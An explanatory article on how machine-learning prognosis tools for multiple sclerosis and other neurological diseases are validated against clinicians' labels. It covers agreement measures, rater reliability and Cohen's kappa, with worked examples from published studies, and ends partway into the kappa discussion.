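# Checking machine-learning prognosis tools against clinicians' labels in chronic neurological disease: agreement measures and their limits

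## Predicted disease course, clinicians' labels and later outcomes

A machine-learning prognosis tool is a program that uses patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate how a patient's illness will develop. Researchers build such tools for chronic neurological diseases such as multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Patients with the same diagnosis can fare very differently, so a reliable forecast would help them and their doctors weigh risky treatments.

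Researchers test a tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, an answer they treat as correct. The reference standard is often a clinician-assigned label, which is a category or score that a clinician gave the patient. The value of a good match depends on what the clinician was judging and when.

### Why multiple sclerosis is hard to forecast

In multiple sclerosis (MS) the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, and nerve signals slow or fail. About 2.9 million people have the disease, according to Ganjgahi, Häring and colleagues (2025) in *AI-driven reclassification of multiple sclerosis progression*. Cleveland Clinic's *It's time for a new framework for characterizing multiple sclerosis* defines the standard names neurologists use for its course. Relapsing-remitting MS brings acute attacks, or relapses, with partial or complete recovery in between. Secondary progressive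 MS starts that way, then worsens gradually. Primary progressive MS worsens gradually from the start. *Proportion and characteristics of secondary progressive multiple sclerosis in five European registries* reports that about 85% of patients begin with the relapsing-remitting label.

Many tools try to predict the change from the relapsing-remitting to the secondary progressive phase. Seccia, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Use for Prognostic Purposes in Multiple Sclerosis*, explain why this is difficult. Relapses occur at random, and the relapsing-remitting phase varies enormously in length, with half of patients converting within about 30 years of onset. Many factors, such as age at onset, sex, smoking, early relapse rate and lesions on the first brain scan, correlate with the disease course across populations, but nobody had validated any of them for predicting an individual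 patient's course. Drugs also delay the progressive phase, so the course depends on future treatment decisions. Little had changed by March 2026, when *Early Prognostic Factors in Multiple Sclerosis* reported that no prognostic tool was yet recommended for widespread use in individual patients. Most lacked external validation, which tests a tool on patients from a place or period not used to build it.

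No biological marker identifies the transition between the phases, so the neurologist judges it from the patient's history and disability, usually late. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues, 2025) gives an average delay of three years. The label is also hard to remove. In *MS Spotlight*, an article from the European Committee for Treatment and Research in MS (ECTRIMS), the neurologist Fred Lublin remarks that once a patient has the progressive label "you can't take it back", although progression sometimes stops.

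Some researchers doubt that the phases are separate. Ganjgahi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to examinations, scans and relapse records from about 8,000 trial patients without building the phase names into it. A larger number of overlapping states, along a gradient of severity, fit the data better than the traditional phases. Thompson, Lublin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a biologically informed description of multiple sclerosis disease course*, propose a roadmap towards new descriptions. The old names still guide treatment and access to drugs, so a tool that reproduces them is useful. But experts drew the line between the phases across a gradual change, so a mismatch between the tool's label and the clinician's close to that line may mean very little.

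### Disability as a number

The other label used throughout MS research is a score on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which the neurologist John Kurtzke published in 1983. The scale runs from 0, a normal neurological examination, to 10, death due to MS, and rises in half-point steps above 1.0. A neurologist assigns the score by examining the patient. According to MS Trust's *Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS)*, scores from 1.0 to 4.5 apply to people who can walk unaided and depend on impairment in eight functional systems of the brain, while walking impairment defines the scores from 5.0 to 9.5. In the full scale, which the Institute of Medicine's *Multiple Sclerosis* (2001) reproduces, a patient at 4.0 can walk some 500 metres without aid or rest. A patient at 6.0 needs a cane, crutch or brace to walk about 100 metres, and a patient at 7.0 is essentially restricted to a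 wheelchair.

The scores are ordered but not evenly spaced. Critics point out that the step from 1.0 to 2.0 represents a different amount of disability from the step from 4.0 to 5.0. The upper part of the scale gives little weight to arm and hand function, and no part of it covers mood or energy. Two examiners can also score the same patient differently.

### What goes in and what comes out

Most of these tools come from supervised learning. Researchers supply records of patients for whom they already know the answer, and an algorithm adjusts itself until its outputs fit those answers. The contents of the records vary widely. Brichetto, Monti Bragadin and colleagues (2019), in *The hidden information in patient-reported outcomes and clinician-assessed outcomes*, started from 143 items per visit, mostly questionnaire answers and test scores. Daumer, Neuhaus and colleagues (2007), in *Prognosis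 of the individual course of disease*, describe an older tool that takes five facts: recent relapses, disease duration, age at onset, current EDSS and current course. It finds the most similar patients among 1,059 people from the placebo arms of drug trials and displays what happened to them.

The output can take several forms:

- **A category**, such as relapsing-remitting or secondary progressive.
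- **A score**, such as the EDSS a patient will have in two years.
- **A probability.** DAAE-M, a calculator whose developers describe it in NeurologyLive's *What Can We Expect From Machine Learning Predictions in Daily Clinical Neurology?* (2026), gives the risk of progression within five years. They compare it to a weather forecast.
- **A time to an event.** The ALS tool in *A meaningful prediction of functional decline in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2025) draws five curves for each patient, showing how the chance of still being free of serious trouble with speech, swallowing, handwriting, walking or breathing falls over time.

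Researchers can check a predicted category patient by patient, but they need a group of patients to check a probability such as 30%. If the tool is well calibrated, about three in ten of the patients given a 30% forecast should have the event. To count correct and incorrect predictions, a researcher must first choose a cut-off that turns each probability into yes or no.

### Three things that go by the name of clinician label

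The first is a judgement of the patient's present state. Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues trained their tool on the Swedish MS register to output the patient's diagnosis at each hospital visit, either relapsing-remitting or secondary progressive MS. They distinguish this from estimating the future risk of transition, although they call it prediction. The tool's output matched the clinical diagnosis for 94.1% of 3,595 test patients at their last recorded visit.

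Clinicians can also make forecasts. In *Prognostic Risk Estimates of Patients with Multiple Sclerosis and Their Physicians* (2013), Heesen, Gaissmaier and colleagues asked six physicians in Hamburg to estimate how likely their patients were to reach EDSS 6 or higher within one year and within three. They compared these estimates with the output of the placebo-arm tool.

Finally, the outcome may be a clinician's rating of the patient at follow-up. Researchers usually use a rule to turn this rating into an event. In *HerMeS*, a study of the Italian MS register, Guerra, Lucisano and colleagues (2026) count disability as worsened when the EDSS rises by 1.5 points from a starting score of 0, by 1.0 point from the middle of the scale, or by 0.5 points from above 6.0. The rise must still be present six months later, because a relapse can raise the score temporarily.

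Scores measured against different kinds of label cannot be compared directly. Brichetto and colleagues' method identified the current phase with an accuracy of about 86.0% against the recorded course, and predicted the phase at the next visit, four months later, with 82.6% accuracy. The second figure may reflect little forecasting ability. Patients typically take many years to change phase, so few will do so in any four months, and a forecast that simply repeated the current recorded phase would probably score very well. The paper gives no figure for such a forecast.

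### One patient, two tools

Anna is an imaginary 45-year-old patient with an EDSS of 4.5. Her neurologist records relapsing-remitting MS and estimates a 20% chance that she will reach EDSS 6 within three years. Tool A produces the same label and probability, while Tool B produces a label of secondary progressive MS and a probability of 70%. Three years later, another neurologist rates Anna at 6.0, and her score is the same six months later.

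If a study uses the present phase as its reference standard, A is right and B is wrong. A also matches the neurologist's forecast, while B is far from it. If the study instead uses the EDSS at follow-up, with a cut-off of 50%, B is right and A is wrong.

Anna's case alone cannot show which tool is better, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models* makes this point more generally.

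*Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks* (2025) notes that the course a patient actually follows is only one of several plausible ones, so scoring brain-lesion forecasts against that course can penalise reasonable ones.

At their last visit, 179 patients in the Swedish study were in Anna's position, with a relapsing-remitting diagnosis but a tool output of secondary progressive. For 111 of them, the output had switched from relapsing-remitting at an earlier visit. Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues suggest that some such mismatches are early detections, which is plausible given the three-year delay in diagnosis. Other mismatches are errors. Among the relapsing-remitting patients whom the tool misclassified most often, about 17% fell into groups where they judged the tool to be wrong, including people whose high EDSS came from poor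 recovery after relapses. Only later follow-up could show which of the 179 were early detections and which were mistakes.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement, or concordance, is how often or how closely two sources' labels for the same patients match, whether or not either source is right. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a prediction matches the reference standard. The two terms are easily confused because the calculation can be identical, but accuracy also assumes that the reference standard is correct.

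Heesen and colleagues measured agreement between physicians' risk estimates and the tool's. The two ranked patients' risk similarly, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.62 (1 would mean an identical order, 0 no relation). On average, they differed by 5 percentage points for the one-year risk and 11 for the three-year risk. The physicians had not seen the tool's estimates, so they could not have copied them. But the study did not check which patients later reached EDSS 6. Both sets of estimates were also most closely related to the same two facts, the current EDSS and the current course, and forecasters who rely on the same facts tend to agree even when those facts are misleading.

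A later outcome is a better test of a forecast than a clinician's label, though a clinician still has to rate the EDSS. The result also depends on how the outcome is defined. *Five-year outcome in the copaxone observatory* (Lebrun-Frenay, Moulignier and colleagues, 2019) describes a French cohort in which neurologists judged that 134 patients had become secondary progressive. Only 56 of them (41.8%) met a fixed rule that required a rise in EDSS and no relapse over the previous year. For the other 78, a tool that forecast progression would be right by the neurologist's judgement but wrong by the rule.

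### The two-by-two table

When both the prediction and the reference standard are yes or no, four counts describe the whole result. Suppose a tool predicts whether each of 100 patients will reach EDSS 6 within three years, and 20 of them do.

| Tool's forecast | Reached EDSS 6 | Did not reach EDSS 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| No | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
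| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The prevalence, the share of patients who belong to the category, is 20%. The basic rates are these:

- **Accuracy** against the follow-up EDSS is (16 + 72) / 100, or 88%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flagged: 16 / 20, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the outcome whom it left unflagged: 72 / 80, or 90%.
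- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome: 16 / 24, or 67%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of unflagged patients who did not: 72 / 76, or 95%.

A patient who receives a "yes" needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that the "yes" is correct. Here one "yes" in three is wrong, which is more than the 88% and 90% figures suggest.

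Guerra and colleagues published a real table of this kind, but for a fixed rule rather than a machine-learning tool. They adapted the entry criteria of HERCULES, a drug trial in secondary progressive MS without relapses, and applied them to 20,306 patients. The reference was the treating neurologist's label, which they call "pragmatic" because no accepted gold standard exists. The rule and the neurologist both classified 326 patients as secondary progressive. The neurologist alone classified 540 this way, the rule alone 1,277, and neither 18,163. Against the neurologist's label, the rule had an accuracy of 91.1%, a sensitivity of 37.6%, a specificity of 93.4%, a positive predictive value of 20.3% and a negative predictive value of 97.1%.

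If the rule is the reference instead, the same counts give the neurologist a sensitivity of 20.3% and a positive predictive value of 37.6%. These two values have swapped, as have specificity and negative predictive value, while accuracy stays at 91.1%. The counts cannot show which source is wrong, because the researcher assumes one is right by choosing it as the reference. In this case, much of the mismatch comes from the definitions. The rule excludes anyone with a relapse in the 24 months before conversion, but 421 of the neurologists' 866 patients had relapsed in the 24 months before their recorded conversion. The rule could not have agreed with the neurologists on those dates, however well it worked.

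### From label to inference

A validation study compares a tool's predictions with labels, then uses the score to support a claim about what the tool can do. In the Swedish register study, a typical example, the label was the diagnosis on record at each patient's last visit. The tool made predictions for 3,595 patients whose records were not used to train it, and comparing these with the labels gave a score of 94.1%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, is roughly 93.3% to 94.8%. In the imaginary table, where the sensitivity of 80% is based on only 20 patients, the interval would be about 58% to 92%. The Swedish figures support the claim that the tool reproduces the phase labels of Swedish neurologists at the same visit. A claim that it predicts disability several years ahead would need to be tested against a follow-up rating.

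## How clinicians' labels are made and how far clinicians agree

The Swedish register holds one diagnosis for each visit, so it cannot show how often a second neurologist would have disagreed with the first. Reliability studies measure this by having two or more clinicians label the same patients. Agreement in these studies ranges from poor to excellent. Much of the variation depends on what the clinicians could see, which criteria they applied, when they recorded the label, and how researchers combined their opinions.

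### From examination to label

A clinician's label depends on what the clinician can observe. In *Reliability of televisits for patients with mild relapsing–remitting multiple sclerosis*, one neurologist examined 40 patients in person and another examined them by video. Cohen's kappa for their EDSS scores was only 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average scores differed by 0.05 points because higher and lower video scores cancelled out. Agreement was worst for vision, with a kappa of 0.13. Both the examiner and the setting changed, so the study cannot separate the effect of video from disagreement between the two neurologists.

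Clinicians also disagree when they all examine the patient in person. *Disease Severity and Progression in Progressive Supranuclear Palsy and Multiple System Atrophy* describes a test of a new rating scale for two diseases that resemble Parkinson's, with 33 evaluators and 116 patients. Afterwards, the evaluators attributed their differences to symptoms that fluctuated during the day, varying interview techniques, signs that took expertise to notice, and different interpretations of the same item.

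The clinician then applies criteria to the observations. The standard scale for Parkinson's disease is the MDS-UPDRS, the Movement Disorder Society's version of the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale. *Using AI to measure Parkinson's disease severity at home* describes how a rater watches a patient tap finger and thumb, then gives a score of 0 (normal), 1 (slight), 2 (mild), 3 (moderate) or 4 (severe). Two raters can see the same slowness and disagree on whether it is slight or mild. Even precise criteria vary from study to study. *Treating to target in multiple sclerosis*, a review of outcome measures, counts 672 definitions of EDSS worsening, which differ in the size of the rise, the confirmation they require and the starting score they use.

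When clinicians label a patient's prognosis, their criterion may be unwritten. Doctors who plan end-of-life care often use the "surprise question", which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 12 months. An answer of "no" means a poor prognosis. In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, general practitioners answered the question for 20 imaginary patients (not neurological ones) and also estimated each patient's risk of death. On average they switched to "no" at a risk of about 50%, but the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so one doctor could start answering "no" at a 30% risk and another at 70%. Individual doctors also typically wavered between the two answers over a range of 17 percentage points.

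The timing of a label matters too. Many people with Parkinson's move better while their medication is working than after it wears off, so their score depends on the time of their appointment. In MS, neurologists are reluctant to record secondary progression, which delays the label by years.

### Turning several opinions into one label

When several clinicians label a patient, researchers usually need a single answer to compare with the tool's. The simplest method is a majority vote. Cif, Demailly and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping*, show how much the size of the majority matters. They trained a tool on videos of adults to detect eight kinds of involuntary movement, then tested it on routine videos of 12 children with genetic movement disorders. Five specialists judged whether each child had each kind of movement, which gave 96 labels.

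When a label of "present" required votes from at least three of the five specialists, 29.2% of the labels were "present". The share fell to 22.9% when four votes were required and to 18.8% when all five were. All five specialists saw dystonia (sustained, twisting muscle contractions) in every child, so including it makes the drop look smaller. Without dystonia, the number of "present" labels falls from 16 to 10 to 6 out of 84, calculated from the published percentages.

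The voting rule also changed which version of the tool scored better. Cif and colleagues adjusted the tool's cut-offs using five of the children and tested it on the other seven. They scored it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of movement types that both the tool and the experts marked present, divided by the number that either marked present. The adjustment raised the score from 0.548 to 0.633 under the three-vote rule but lowered it from 0.655 to 0.512 under the unanimous rule. Neither comparison is strong evidence with only seven children, but researchers who choose the voting rule after seeing the results can also choose which version scores better.

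Another option is to leave out disputed labels. This raised the adjusted tool's score to between 0.71 and 0.79, but it also removed 22% to 32% of the labels in the full group of children, and these were the labels experts found hardest.

In adjudication, a senior clinician or a panel settles the difficult cases. In *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)*, Zhang, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) used a panel when labelling 438 seizure videos from 116 patients for 20 features, such as stiffening or jerking. Epilepsy specialists first trained a team of annotators on 76 videos. The annotators labelled another 75 on their own, and their average kappa with the clinicians was 0.84. They then labelled the remaining 287 and brought challenging cases to three experts, who settled disagreements by vote.

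The agreement of 0.84 is high partly because the annotators had just learned the task from the specialists. It shows that they could reproduce their teachers' labels, but it is little evidence that specialists from another hospital would agree. The videos were also easier to label than ordinary footage, because reviewers had picked clips with clear movement and an unobstructed view of the body. A panel can correct only the videos referred to it, so it may never see those that an annotator labelled confidently but wrongly.

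Latent-class models take a different approach. They treat the patient's true category as unknown, and estimate it together with each rater's error rates. The best known is the Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It works like this:

1. Give each patient a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Using those labels, estimate the prevalence of each category and how often each rater gives each label to patients in each category.
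3. Using those rates, recalculate the probability that each patient belongs to each category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the model estimates that 20% of patients have progressive disease. Rater A detects 90% of them and wrongly labels 5% of the other patients as progressive. Raters B and C each detect 60% and wrongly label 20%. For one patient, B and C say "progressive" and A says "not progressive". A majority vote gives "progressive". The model multiplies the prevalence by the probability of each rater's answer:

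- **Progressive:** 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0072
- **Not progressive:** 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0304

The probability that the patient has progressive disease is 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.0304), or 19%, so the model sides with A.

The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true category is fixed. Neurologists who trained together may well share mistakes. If B and C do, their agreement will raise the model's estimates of their accuracy and lower its estimate of A's. For a yes-or-no label, the method also needs at least three raters unless researchers add further assumptions. Two raters' labels supply only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each rater.

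### Agreement on the EDSS

*Systematic literature review and validity evaluation of the Expanded Disability Status Scale* reports published kappas between EDSS raters of 0.32 to 0.76 for the overall score and 0.23 to 0.58 for the individual functional systems. Scores vary more between 1.0 and 3.5 than higher on the scale, as would be expected, because low scores are based on the functional-system grades. Patients in the video study had a median EDSS of 1.0, which may help explain its poor result.

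Much of the remaining spread comes from what researchers count as agreement. Almost all the studies in the review report good to perfect reliability once they allow a difference of 1.5 points. But the Italian register study counted a rise of 1.0 from the middle of the scale as worsening, so two raters could agree within 1.5 points while one recorded a deterioration and the other did not. *A comparative analysis of Patient-Reported Expanded Disability Status Scale tools* found that one questionnaire that patients filled in themselves matched the EDSS exactly for 27% of patients and within 1.5 points for 82%.

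The same caution applies to a Swiss trial of 100 people with MS, reported in *Neurostatus-SMARTCARE clinical trial* (Mallucci, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024). Each patient was examined once by one of nine neurologists and once by one of four specially trained health professionals, mostly nurses. The two scores agreed for 87% of patients, but the trial counted certain near matches as agreement. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 81.5% to 92.5%, but that is the width of a 90% interval. A 95% Wilson interval for 87 matches in 100 is about 79% to 92%. The result is still encouraging. Both groups had passed the same certification, and *Treating to target in multiple sclerosis* notes that disagreement on the EDSS depends strongly on training.

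### Agreement on Parkinson's scales

Agreement on single items of the MDS-UPDRS is moderate. In *Perioperative quantification of MDS-UPDRS-III tremor measurements in patients with Parkinson's disease*, two raters scored the tremor of 64 patients and 64 healthy people. Their kappa was 0.51 overall and ranged from 0.44 for tremor during movement to 0.56 for tremor while holding a posture.

Kenny, Azizi and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-rater reliability of hand motor function assessment in Parkinson's disease*, tested whether training helps clinicians agree. Eight clinicians watched videos of six hand movements by 18 patients and two healthy people. They followed the MDS-UPDRS instructions, but marked severity on a 100 mm line instead of choosing a score from 0 to 4. The overall intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients,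 was 0.51. Nearly half the variation therefore came from differences between raters and random error. For postural tremor in the left hand, the ICC was only 0.14.

The clinicians then met for two hours to discuss the videos they had disagreed on most. A few weeks later, six of them rated ten new patients, and the overall ICC was 0.70. This training probably explains some of the improvement, but how much is uncertain because two raters had dropped out, the patients were different, and no untrained group rated the second set of videos.

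Clinicians seem to agree much more closely on total scores than on single items. In *Cognitive training and promoting a healthy lifestyle*, the protocol of a trial in people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's, two specialists reached an ICC of 0.87 for the whole motor section, though they both rated only ten videos. The 33 evaluators of the scale for Parkinson-like diseases reached 0.94 for its total score, while four of its 83 items had only slight to fair agreement. When raters add up many items, some of their errors cancel. A tool that predicts the total score therefore has a more reliable target than one that predicts a single item, such as tremor in the left hand.

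The specialists who rated the 12 children only had to decide whether a movement was present, but their agreement varied even more. The table gives the share of rater pairs that agreed and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Movement type | Children with a majority label of "present" | Agreement between pairs of raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dystonia | 12 | 100% | undefined |
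| Chorea | 4 | 91.7% | 0.82 |
| Myoclonus | 4 | 91.7% | 0.81 |
| Ballismus | 2 | 80.0% | 0.33 |
| Athetosis | 5 | 63.3% | 0.21 |
| Stereotypies | 1 | about 75% (calculated) | 0.10 |
| Tremor | 0 | 81.7% | −0.02 |
| Tics | 0 | 93.3% | −0.03 |
| All types | 28 labels | 84.6% | 0.64 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, but agreement was poor on athetosis, a slow writhing movement. One specialist saw it in two of the children and another in eight. The low kappas for tremor and tics are weaker evidence of disagreement, because kappa becomes unstable when almost every label is "absent".

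### Agreement on a forecast

Ebke, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *The "Surprise Question" in Neurorehabilitation*, asked two doctors the 12-month surprise question about each of 279 patients at a German clinic. One was the treating neurorehabilitation physician, and the other was a palliative care physician with no neurological training. Nearly half the patients had had an ischaemic stroke, 14 had MS and 29 had neurodegenerative disorders. The doctors agreed on a good prognosis for 164 patients and a poor one for 42, and disagreed about the other 73.

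The published counts give an agreement of 73.8% and a kappa between 0.35 and 0.40. The exact kappa cannot be calculated because the paper does not break down the 73 disagreements by which doctor was more pessimistic.

A one-year follow-up suggests why the neurologists and the palliative care physician disagreed. Ebke and colleagues traced 236 patients, of whom 34 had died. The neurologists had given a poor prognosis to 17 of those 34 and to 28 of the 202 survivors, while the palliative care physician had given one to 23 of the 34 and to 60 of the survivors (counts calculated from the published rates). The palliative care physician therefore caught more of the deaths but raised many more false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity was almost the same, at 68% for the neurologists and 69% for the palliative care physician. They seem to have been about equally good at distinguishing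 patients who would die from those who would survive, but to have used different risk thresholds for a poor prognosis. A tool trained on one doctor's labels would learn that doctor's threshold.

Clinicians can also disagree about individual patients even when their totals are similar. In *Identification of Dutch hospital inpatients with possible palliative care needs*, which covered general hospital patients, nurses gave a poor prognosis to 32% and physicians to 35%, but they disagreed about 21% of patients (kappa 0.53).

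### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied how disagreements between clinicians affect the models trained on their labels. The study was in intensive care, not neurology. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels.

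The models agreed only modestly in internal validation, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. On 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Fleiss' kappa was lower, at 0.236. The average kappa between pairs of models on those records was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

Carelessness does not explain all of this disagreement. Two of the consultants labelled consistently enough for a model to learn their habits well, yet one gave the most severe label to 10% of the records and the other to 1.7%. The kappa between their models was 0.27. However, 60 records are very few for training a model with five possible labels, so the small sample probably caused some of the differences between models.

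Pooling the labels did not help much. A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 in Bern on a scale from 0 to 1, while one trained only on the votes of the consultants whose labels were easiest to learn scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how learnable each expert's labels are before taking a vote. But the test counted only an A as correct for patients about to leave intensive care alive, and only an E for those about to die, so a model trained on the labels of a consultant who avoided the ends of the scale would do badly, however sound the consultant's judgements were. The researchers also did not know what had happened to the 60 Glasgow patients, so they could not check which consultants had been right.

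### Labels that depend on the tool or its inputs

The Glasgow consultants saw only the six measurements that the models received. This suited a study of how judgements differ, but it would be a serious fault in validating a prognosis tool, because a label based on the tool's own inputs is too easy to reproduce. For example, a tool given walking distance and use of a cane can work out an EDSS of 6.0 from the score's definition. It would then agree closely with the neurologist without showing any ability to predict.

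Researchers can avoid this by removing the inputs that overlap with the label or by choosing a label that rests on separate evidence. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose separate evidence in *Predicting cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease*. Their label was a score below a cut-off at six months on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. Their models used age, education, blood tests and medical history.

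Seeing the tool's output can also bias the clinician's label. Suppose Anna's neurologist is unsure whether she has relapsing-remitting or secondary progressive MS, and sees that Tool B's answer is secondary progressive. If the neurologist chooses that label because of the tool's answer, Tool B gains a match without being any more accurate. Blinding prevents this by having the clinician record the label before seeing the output, or by having a colleague who never sees it assign the label.

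In Yang and colleagues' study, neurologists who did not know the predictions confirmed the outcomes. Such blinding is easy in a retrospective study, where the outcomes are often recorded before the tool exists, but much harder once a clinic uses the tool every day. Blinding also cannot make a doubtful label reliable. By Yang and colleagues' definition, 283 of 514 patients developed cognitive impairment within six months, although none had it at the start. This is unusually fast for Parkinson's disease and suggests a problem with the definition or the selection of patients.

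Studies of agreement between clinicians need blinding for the same reason. In the Swiss EDSS trial, the neurologists and the health professionals did not see each other's scores. Mallucci and colleagues also switched off the scoring software's live feedback, which could have nudged both groups towards the same answer. Some dependence is difficult to remove. Cif and colleagues concede that their raters could sometimes guess the diagnosis from the movements alone. Two of the five specialists who labelled the children had also labelled the adult training videos, so the tool may have scored higher partly because it had learned their personal habits.

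### Expert agreement as a yardstick

Researchers use agreement between clinicians as a yardstick for these tools. A tool that matches a neurologist's label for 75% of patients is doing as well as a colleague if a second neurologist would also match the first for 75%.

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) gives a fair way to compare a tool's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. It divides the tool's average agreement with the individual experts by the average agreement between pairs of experts. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, the tool agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. All the comparisons must use the same patients and the same measure of agreement. The paper applied this method to the diagnoses that seven physicians and several language models drew from 360 medical conversations.

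Suppose three neurologists agree with one another on 70%, 75% and 80% of patients, and a tool agrees with them on 73%, 74% and 78%. Both averages are 75%, so the ratio of the tool's average to the neurologists' is 1.0. Kopanichuk and colleagues also define an "optimistic" ratio, which divides the tool's best result by the experts' worst, giving 78 / 70, or 1.11, in this example. This second ratio is poor evidence that a tool matches experts, because adding another expert can raise it but never lower it.

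Many studies score the tool against a consensus and then compare the result with the agreement between individual experts. That comparison favours the tool. Imagine that three neurologists each give the right yes-or-no label for 80% of patients, and that their mistakes are independent. The expected agreement can then be calculated:

| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One neurologist with another | 68% |
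| A fourth, equally good neurologist with the majority of the three | 74% |
| One of the three with the majority, including that neurologist's own vote | 84% |
| A perfect tool with one neurologist | 80% |
| A perfect tool with the majority of the three | 90% |

Any two of the three neurologists agree on 68% of patients, but a tool can agree with their majority label more often than that. The majority is right for about 90% of patients, more often than any single member, because two members can outvote a third who is wrong. A tool no better than a fourth neurologist would therefore score 74% against the majority and appear to beat the experts. The fair comparison is with an expert's score against a consensus of the other experts. Real neurologists share some of their mistakes, which reduces the majority's advantage but does not usually remove it.

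Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design outside neurology in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They tested an automated grader of medical answers on 1,296 judgements, and its kappa with the majority vote of three physicians was 0.861. They also scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements, and the average kappa was 0.810. The grader's kappa was higher than the physicians', so agreement between physicians is not a strict ceiling on a grader's score. Zhao and colleagues do not treat the grader's higher scores on the most ambiguous judgements as evidence that it grades better than physicians.

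The agreement figures for the children's videos don't allow a fair comparison between the tool and the specialists. After adjustment, the tool gave the majority's answer for 83.9% of labels, and pairs of specialists agreed on 84.6%. The tool's figure comes from seven children and a majority vote, while the specialists' figure comes from all 12 children and individual opinions. A fair test would compare the tool with each of the five specialists, and the specialists with one another, on the same seven children.

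## Correcting agreement for chance: kappa and its alternatives

Percentage agreement can also be high by chance. When two raters both give most patients the same label, they agree often even if their labels are unrelated. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for chance agreement, and it became the most widely used measure of agreement between two raters. Statisticians have since proposed several alternatives, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion about a tool. A Swedish study of multiple sclerosis published enough counts to calculate all of these measures.

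### A tool with two inputs

In *Accurate classification of secondary progression in multiple sclerosis using a decision tree*, Ramanujam, Zhu and colleagues (2020) wanted a uniform way to label patients as relapsing-remitting or secondary progressive. For 14,387 patients in the Swedish MS register, they used the latest phase recorded by each patient's neurologist as the reference standard. Three of the four machine-learning methods they compared had the same accuracy, 89.3%. They chose the decision tree, a series of simple questions, because doctors can follow its rules by hand.

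The final tree uses only the patient's latest EDSS score and age at that visit. Leaving out sex and disease duration lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The tree labels everyone with an EDSS below 3 relapsing-remitting and everyone above 6 secondary progressive. Between those scores, the label changes at a lower EDSS in older patients. The tree would label Anna, the imaginary 45-year-old with an EDSS of 4.5, secondary progressive, with a probability of 76%. A year earlier, with the same EDSS, it would have labelled her relapsing-remitting, with a 38% probability of secondary progression.

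The team built and tested the tree on the same Swedish patients. This usually makes a tool look more accurate than it is, but a tree that sorts 14,387 people into only nine groups has little capacity to overfit. The external validation, on 5,431 patients from British Columbia, was a harder test, and the tree matched the neurologist's recorded phase 82.0% of the time. Some of the agreement in both countries is expected because neurologists, like the tree, use the EDSS when they judge progression.

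Neurologists' reluctance to record progression may also affect this reference standard. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that neurologists hesitate because most MS drugs are meant for the relapsing phase, so a diagnosis of secondary progressive disease leaves the patient with fewer options. The tree labelled 622 patients as secondary progressive when their neurologists had recorded them as relapsing-remitting. Their median EDSS was 5.5, compared with 1.5 for all relapsing-remitting patients. Some of these mismatches, like those in the later study of the same register, may be early detections of progression.

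### Deriving kappa

The paper gives the number of patients the tree misclassified in each phase, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tree: relapsing-remitting | Tree: secondary progressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neurologist: relapsing-remitting** | 9,208 | 622 | 9,830 |
| **Neurologist: secondary progressive** | 915 | 3,642 | 4,557 |
| **Total** | 10,123 | 4,264 | 14,387 |

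The observed agreement, po, is the share of patients with the same label from both sources: (9,208 + 3,642) / 14,387 = 0.893.

Cohen's method then estimates how often the labels would match by chance, keeping each rater's totals and assuming that the two sets of labels are independent. The neurologists labelled 68.3% of patients relapsing-remitting and the tree labelled 70.4%, so both would give that label to 0.683 × 0.704 = 0.481 of patients. Both would label 0.317 × 0.296 = 0.094 of patients as secondary progressive. The expected agreement, pe, is the sum of these proportions, 0.575.

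Perfect agreement would have been 1 − 0.575 = 0.425 above this level, and the tree managed 0.893 − 0.575 = 0.318. Kappa is the second figure divided by the first:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = 0.318 / 0.425 = 0.75

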